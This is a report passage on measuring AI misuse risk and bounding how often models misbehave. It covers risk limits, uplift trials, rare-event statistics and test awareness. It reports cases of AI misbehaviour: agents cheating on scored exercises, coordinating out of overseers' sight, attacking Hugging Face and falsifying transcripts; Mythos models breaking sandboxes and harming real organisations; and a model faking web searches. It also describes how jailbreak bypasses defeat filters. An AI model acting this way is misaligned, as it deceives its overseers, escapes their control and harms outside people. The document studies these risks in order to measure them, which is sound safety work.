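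The scope of a limit matters as much as its size. US regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same in total. If an AI developer applied one borrowed figure separately to ten misuse scenarios, it would accept ten times the risk it appeared to. The time window matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

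In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers to discuss such limits. Their account of the workshop, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI keeps changing, has little record of past incidents, and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

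That reply is fair as far as newness goes. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking the failure down into smaller ones and giving each a probability. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. Reactor engineers could work from a plant's known components, while analysts of AI misuse have to anticipate what people will think of doing with a general-purpose system.

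### From a limit to a pair of thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit to work out which capabilities need safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, adds a measurable requirement for the safeguards. A company sets its risk tolerance, then translates it into pairs of indicators. Each pair has a *key risk indicator*, which is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and a *key control indicator*, which is a proxy for the protection, such as how often the safeguards work.

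Suppose a company will tolerate an added risk of 1 catastrophe in 1,000 years. Its analysts estimate that a model scoring 60% on some test would add 1 in 100 years without safeguards, so the safeguards have to prevent 90% of that harm. If a model scoring 80% would add 1 in 20 years, its safeguards have to prevent 98%. The companies' present frameworks do not specify how much better the safeguards must be for a more capable model, as this scheme does.

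Using the same unit for different dangers also lets a company compare them. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly allow far more risk in one area than in another. The scheme depends on the middle step, where analysts convert a test score into a yearly risk.

### How SaferAI converts test scores into harm

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a six-step method for estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the companies' frameworks. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

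1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this gives hundreds of combinations, so they keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They split the chance of success further into the steps of the attack, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.
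3. Estimate a baseline for attackers without useful AI, from incident reports and other records. An outside expert reviews the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities sent to one of them, who objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The cyber models use two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
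5. Ask experts how AI would change each factor. They answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step if a given benchmark task were the hardest its AI could solve. They estimate alone, discuss their answers, and then estimate again.
6. Simulate. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The result is a distribution of expected yearly damage.

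The calculation in each run is

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

If every step of the attack is necessary, P(success) is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. Carmakers use a similar chain to get from a hazardous behaviour to an injury, but AI can also change how many people attempt the attack.

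Because these factors multiply, small increases in each can greatly increase the total damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate to 6% and increases the damage per success by 10%, the total rises to about $119 million. An evaluation of how well the AI carries out attacks might detect only the rise in the success rate from 5% to 6%.

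### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that the best AI available in autumn 2025 would increase expected damage. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase across scenarios. They do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, and their method gives good reasons for caution.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them, which took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

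In the one scenario with both human and language model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. If the human ones were, the other eight models may understate the risk considerably.

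The language model was also inconsistent, sometimes predicting less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks. In two scenarios it estimated that current AI would reduce the damage, partly because it predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The average damage in these estimates also fell because the model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very damaging outcomes.

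Simulated experts' answers can also vary less than those of real experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares how language models and 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. The middle 90% of models gave probabilities between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A simulation using only the models' answers would give a much narrower interval without better evidence.

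The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

The cyber models also leave out safeguards. They assume attackers have full use of the AI, because determined people could get around the protections of the time, so they estimate what this report calls inherent risk. To estimate residual risk, a company would also need the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the models' result by that probability.

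### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to a rarer and worse danger. Suppose that 20 capable groups a year try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success without AI. That makes 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. A new model doubles each group's chance, which adds another 0.01. Safeguards stop 90% of the addition, so the residual risk from the model is 0.001 a year, or one catastrophe in 1,000 years:

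added risk = groups × P(success) × (uplift − 1) × share not stopped = 20 × 1/2,000 × 1 × 0.1

Uplift here is the factor by which the model multiplies a group's chance of success. The number of groups and their chance of success are both guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the possible results are as follows.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups per year | 2 | 20 | 200 |
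| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Catastrophes per year without AI | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Added by the model without safeguards | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Added by the model with safeguards | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The estimate ranges from one catastrophe in 100,000 years to one in ten years. If the company's limit were one in 10,000 years, the estimate couldn't show whether the model met it.

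History can rule out part of the range. The high column implies a catastrophe every year even without AI, which people would have noticed. If there had been none in 30 years, the rule of three would put the baseline below 0.1 a year at 95% confidence, and the residual risk below 0.01. Murray and colleagues argue similarly that the lack of recent biological weapons attacks sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But such bounds assume that past groups were about as numerous and as able as future ones will be. The top of the remaining range is also still 1,000 times the bottom.

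A simulation would usually give a narrower range than the table, because the two guesses are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction. If the tenfold ranges are 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the combined interval is a factor of 26 either way instead of 100. Independence is doubtful, because if an attack is easier than experts think, more groups will try it and a larger share of them will succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that could be linked, and according to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that all the factors are independent.

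The central estimate can also mislead a company that cares about average harm. With the same independent intervals, the mean is about seven times the central estimate because the high values raise it. The company could truthfully publish "one in 1,000 years" as its best guess even though its own uncertainty implied an average closer to one in 140 years.

### Asking experts about biological attacks

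Several groups have asked people to estimate the real figures. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers, five of them superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), gave similar median estimates with high uncertainty.

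*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* draws on forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

The two studies agree fairly well, with increases of about sevenfold and fivefold. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the people involved probably relied on much the same evidence.

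A larger survey suggests that such answers also depend on the question. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks above 10% over five years, or roughly 2% a year, even with practical safety measures. Without those measures, they gave at least 10% to each of 18 kinds of AI risk. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not believe that, but treating each answer as a separate, carefully calibrated probability would be a mistake.

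### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the factor in the worked example that researchers can measure most directly. They give some people AI, give others only the internet, and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. The AI models had no safety filters.

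Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But those with AI got further in nearly all the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Because so few people finished, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, over three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

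Using the top of that interval in the worked example would raise the residual risk from 0.001 to 0.0016 a year. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of groups, so better intelligence about who might attack would help more than a better trial.

AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

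The two results are compatible, since an attacker needs both correct plans and the practical skill to carry them out. But the estimate of risk depends heavily on the choice of test. A company that took its uplift factor from the computer tasks would get 4.2, and one that took it from the laboratory would get 1.4. Because the formula above uses the uplift factor minus one, the first figure gives eight times as much added risk as the second.

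Trials with novices may also miss the people who would benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Both trials used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. Developers run faster studies on newer models, but these provide weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's new model or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. The lack of a significant difference in a small trial cannot establish that, and comparing two models does not by itself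 show how much either helps beyond internet access alone.

Even a precise measurement of uplift in a trial would not show how much that uplift raises risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Superforecasters had predicted the original trial's results better than specialists in biosecurity and virology, which matters for methods that choose experts by subject knowledge.

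Trials may soon be the only way to measure uplift. Jackson and colleagues note that as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe how well they would do without it.

### Safeguards and people who look for ways around them

Evidence on safeguards is thinner. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This self-reported figure is a warning about the models of 2025, but it doesn't show how many requests the safeguards blocked or whether the answers would have been enough for an attack.

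A developer can measure a failure rate with its own tests, but the result applies only to requests like those in the tests, as is also true of xAI's limit on answers.

If a filter lets through only 1 in 1,000 phrasings of a harmful request, someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Once they find one, they and everyone they tell get through nearly every time. The filter's average failure rate, though accurate at the start, no longer predicts how often it will fail.

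In the worked example, safeguards stop 90% of the added risk. If a working bypass is public for half the year and the safeguards stop no groups during that time, an average of 55% of the added risk remains, and the residual risk is 0.0055 instead of 0.001. To keep it below 0.002, the developer would have to find and close bypasses fast enough that one is available for no more than about 40 days a year. This assumes that groups try at random times. A patient group that needs only a day of access can wait for the next bypass, so the safeguards would only delay it.

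Glare from low sun doesn't adapt like this, so a carmaker can expect it to cause failures at a similar rate next year. The time needed to discover a bypass and the time needed to repair it may be better measures of a safeguard than the share of test requests it blocks.

Attackers also change their methods, which can invalidate the structure of a risk model as well as its numbers. Murray and colleagues cite the Clop ransomware group, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal their data but now increasingly only steals data. A model that treated encryption as necessary would multiply the group's chance of success by the probability of completing a step it no longer needs.

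Defenders also adapt, for example by using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. The researchers left this out of the cyber models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Jackson and colleagues point out that the networks behind such models cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other, because influence in them flows in only one direction.

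### Few attempts, heavy losses and missing scenarios

Waymo's injury record became informative because its cars drove hundreds of millions of miles. More use of a model doesn't produce evidence about catastrophic misuse in the same way, because that evidence depends on the number of serious attempts. A carmaker can also shorten its test by adding cars, whereas there is only one world in which to observe catastrophes. By the rule of three, confirming the worked example's residual risk of 0.001 a year from experience alone would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

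Average losses are just as hard to learn from experience. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss per event. That average may depend almost entirely on events nobody has seen. Suppose 99 in 100 attacks kill 10 people and the other one kills a million. The true average is about 10,000 deaths. But there is an 82% chance that the first 20 attacks will all be small, and an analyst who relied on them would estimate the average at 10.

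In SaferAI's method, experts give ranges around an average. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

The formula also assumes that analysts know what kinds of event to include. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that an analyst who relies only on the past will leave out most of what matters with frontier AI. Their remedy has a precedent in terrorism insurance, where the US government has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta at a specified time, street corner and wind direction.

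They propose doing this continuously for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. This separation should make it less likely that whoever writes a vivid scenario also decides how seriously to take it. The process could lower estimates as well as raise them, since a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

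However, it cannot show how much is still missing. Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate for unknown triggering conditions because their test cars keep encountering new ones by chance. Scenarios that people think up aren't a random sample of what could happen, so the rate at which a team comes up with new ones reflects the team more than the remaining danger.

### Why rough numbers might still be worth having

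SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company can't avoid putting numbers on risk. Whoever decides that certain safeguards are good enough for a certain capability has accepted some level of risk, whether or not they have written it down. More testing of the model can't settle some disagreements about capability thresholds. Two people may argue at length before discovering that they both put the chance of disaster at about 5% and disagree only about whether that is acceptable.

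The post also cites nuclear safety as a precedent. Early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, and the criticism that followed led to a better understanding of how reactors fail. Something similar could happen with cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to check predictions against. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong. Nobody could refute a prediction that losses would increase "significantly". This argument is much weaker for biological attacks, where decades could pass without any evidence that one estimate was better than another.

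Koessler and colleagues worry that a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates, and the worked example shows how easily they could. Assuming 10 groups instead of 20, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 2,000, lowers the residual risk from 0.001 to 0.0001. Both inputs are well within the tenfold ranges, so a company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 years without changing its model. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the individual steps, so that none of them can steer the total, and having regulators check the estimates or make their own.

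Comparisons are harder to manipulate than totals, because the most doubtful inputs cancel out. If better safeguards stop 99% of the added risk instead of 90%, the residual risk falls tenfold whether there are 2 groups of attackers or 200. A company can therefore choose between safeguards, or decide which step of an attack to make harder, without knowing how many attackers there are. It still needs that number to decide whether the risk that remains with the better safeguards is acceptable.

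## Whether testing can bound the rate of misaligned behaviour

Misaligned behaviour can occur without an attacker, so a developer doesn't have to guess how many people will try to cause it. The developer could try to measure its rate the way carmakers measure needless braking, by running the model many times and counting failures. Such tests cost far less than driving. By the rule of three, if a model completes a million test conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 3 conversations per million. But if people have a billion conversations with it every day, that bound still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day.

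| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 per 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 |

The largest of these tests would be as big as three days of real use. Whether a developer needs a test that large depends on how much harm one failure does. Three thousand rude answers a day might be acceptable, but three thousand attempts to disable a security system would not.

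### Failures common enough to count

Some misaligned behaviour is frequent enough to measure and does limited harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that in about 35 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A sample of a million conversations would contain about 350 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. A developer could therefore set an acceptance criterion for this behaviour and check it by sampling.

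Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to forecast a model's rate of misaligned behaviour before release. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to test the forecast.

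Forecasts for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for the calculator behaviour, which was 21 times too low.

Sampling error can't explain a miss of that size. Five cases in 300,000 simulated conversations would match the forecast and give a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times the top of that range. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Until developers fix such problems, they need to multiply their bounds by a safety factor. A factor of 21 would raise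 a bound of 3 per million to 63 per million.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They usually did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

Simulating conversations can't reliably find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues put their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that is about 30,000 cases a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but users would encounter it 100 times a day.

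### A certificate modelled on aviation

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical bounds to certify systems. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs the system has to handle, ε. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling, which requires no access to the system's internals. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. Like ISO 21448, the scheme separates the acceptance criterion from the test, but the authority sets the criterion instead of the developer.

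The sampling method, RoMA, suits systems that sort inputs into categories, such as an image classifier that looks for pedestrians. It has four steps.

1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for instance by adding glare.
2. For each copy, record the system's confidence in the likeliest wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
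4. Use the normal curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a failure.

The last step uses the formula

P(failure) = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, t is the score at which the system fails, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation 0.05 and the failure point 0.5, failure is six standard deviations away, so its probability is about one in a billion. Engineers could reach this result with only 1,000 copies. A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results for many randomly chosen inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

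The one-in-a-billion estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose 1 altered copy in 10,000 causes a different kind of mistake. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the formula would understate the failure rate by a factor of 100,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

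The margin for sampling error has the opposite problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of inputs needed for a margin m with a chance α of being wrong:

n = ln(1/α) / (2m²)

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency brake whose limit is one failure in a billion hours. They say a developer can calculate in advance the number of inputs, n, needed for 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure. If the limit applied to each input, a margin of one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion inputs, whereas counting failures would take 4.6 billion inputs with no failures. The developer would also need to convert between units, because the limit is a rate per hour while RoMA measures a probability per altered input.

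When researchers added random typing errors to language models' input text, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution even after the transformation, which rules out a formal certificate. The estimates were still accurate. In one case the method estimated that the model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, and the true share was 94.61%. But accuracy at a failure rate of about 5% is little evidence of accuracy at one in a billion.

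Levy and Perl restrict the certificate to random variation within the agreed range of inputs, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations. It might also miss misalignment, because a model that deceives a user on purpose hasn't confused one category with another.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Near misses can help engineers estimate how often cars will collide. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies the same statistics to language models. Its equivalent of a near miss is a prompt that usually gets a safe answer but has a small chance of getting a bad one. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p.

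They convert each p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores from the test:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line shows how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set is likely to be.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^-6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts does the same, the worst of 10,000 would fail about 1 time in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 time in 15. This forecast is sensitive to the test data. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a failure probability of 10^-4.5 instead, the forecast for the worst of a million would be about 1 failure in 79.

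Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

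Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In cases where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability across a larger set of prompts were off by 0.14 on average. Forecasts of how many prompts would make it the more likely answer were off by a factor of about 11. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

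A developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion prompts in deployment would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million, but Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

Measuring a very small p takes many attempts at the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then correct for the change by importance sampling:

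estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

The method samples answers from an altered version of the model and records whether each one is harmful. It then estimates the original model's failure rate using the probabilities that the original and altered models would give each answer. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

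Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a harmful question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. A small Llama model had about a 1 in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, but a 1 in 700 chance for one of 25 paraphrases that weren't designed to trick it. The failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

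The correction can produce a very inaccurate estimate if the altered model misbehaves differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The altered model fails in the first way 10% of the time, but in the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 from the altered model will almost certainly miss the second kind of failure, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. If the sample does include one, the estimate will be about 1,000 times too high. With hidden misalignment, researchers may not know which behaviour to amplify.

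In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than an altered one, and use more of their compute on unfinished answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals, but its users first have to define a probability distribution over prompts. If that distribution differs from real use, a precise estimate can still be wrong.

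### When tests do not resemble use

Suppose the tests leave out a situation that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails 1 time in 1,000 in that situation. Its overall failure rate is then at least 10 per million, more than three times the bound from a million tests without a failure.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 started in an unplanned situation of this kind. The company was running agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given impossible exercises. In ISO 21448's terms, the impossible exercise was a triggering condition.

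Agents are also hard to test realistically because their work depends on files and online services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using data from about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. At first, a model shown a real session and an imitated one mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code and past responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

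The count also depends on recognising failures. If a grader catches only half of them, a million tests without a detected failure give a bound of 6 per million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Nobody knows what share of strategic deception graders catch, and they often depend on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

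### Models that recognise tests

A language model, unlike a car, may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own past sessions into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of traditional tests as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Simulated deployments were much closer to real use than traditional tests were, with rates of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use on three measures.

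In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, but if it behaved well whenever it suspected one, only the other 4% of tests would be informative. A million successful tests would then count as 40,000, and the bound would rise from 3 to 75 per million. If the model also recognised the remaining tests without mentioning it, testing could not bound the rate of misaligned behaviour.

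Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for this effect.

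In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is one of Anthropic's most encouraging results, but it is hard to interpret. The newer model is probably better behaved, yet it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Neither percentage estimates how often the models would do this in ordinary work, where sandboxes should be stronger.

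A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse, if it believes nothing real is at stake. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

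### Copies that fail together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how their exercises were scored.

If failures always came in groups of 700, a model that averaged 3 failures per million runs would have a 99.6% chance of completing a million runs without a failure, instead of 5%. The developer would need 700 million runs for the same confidence.

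Tests of single agents can also miss what agents do in groups, however many times the developer repeats them, because an agent tested alone has no others to coordinate with. METR found that agents together achieved things none could have managed alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received an assignment traceable to one coordinating agent.

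METR's figures are approximate because its investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because the data left out a small part of the activity. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A developer who counts failures from an agent's own records has to allow for such falsification.

### Counts that start again with each model

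Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differed in the sandbox, which shows that one version's failure rate may be a poor guide to the next version's. This is less of a problem for AI developers than for carmakers when failures are frequent, because a developer can rerun a million conversations much faster than a fleet can repeat millions of miles. But only actual use produces enough data to measure rare failures, and developers have to start collecting that data again with each model.

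The rate of misbehaviour can change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a bound estimated the week before release might not hold a month later.

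### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Suppose society would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an irreversible catastrophe. Showing from experience that the risk is below this limit would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, during which neither the models nor the world changed.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't shorten the test. At a billion conversations a day, each can have at most a 1 in 3.7 million billion chance of starting the catastrophe. Testing for that rate would take about 11 million billion conversations, which is again 30,000 years of use. A developer could run simulated conversations faster, but a simulation can't establish whether a real attempt would succeed.

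A catastrophe that nobody survived would end the test at the first failure, and no one would be left to record it. Any record that people can consult will therefore show zero such failures, whatever the true risk.

Severity creates a separate problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Probability multiplied by severity would then be infinite whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, so the product couldn't show which of two models is safer.

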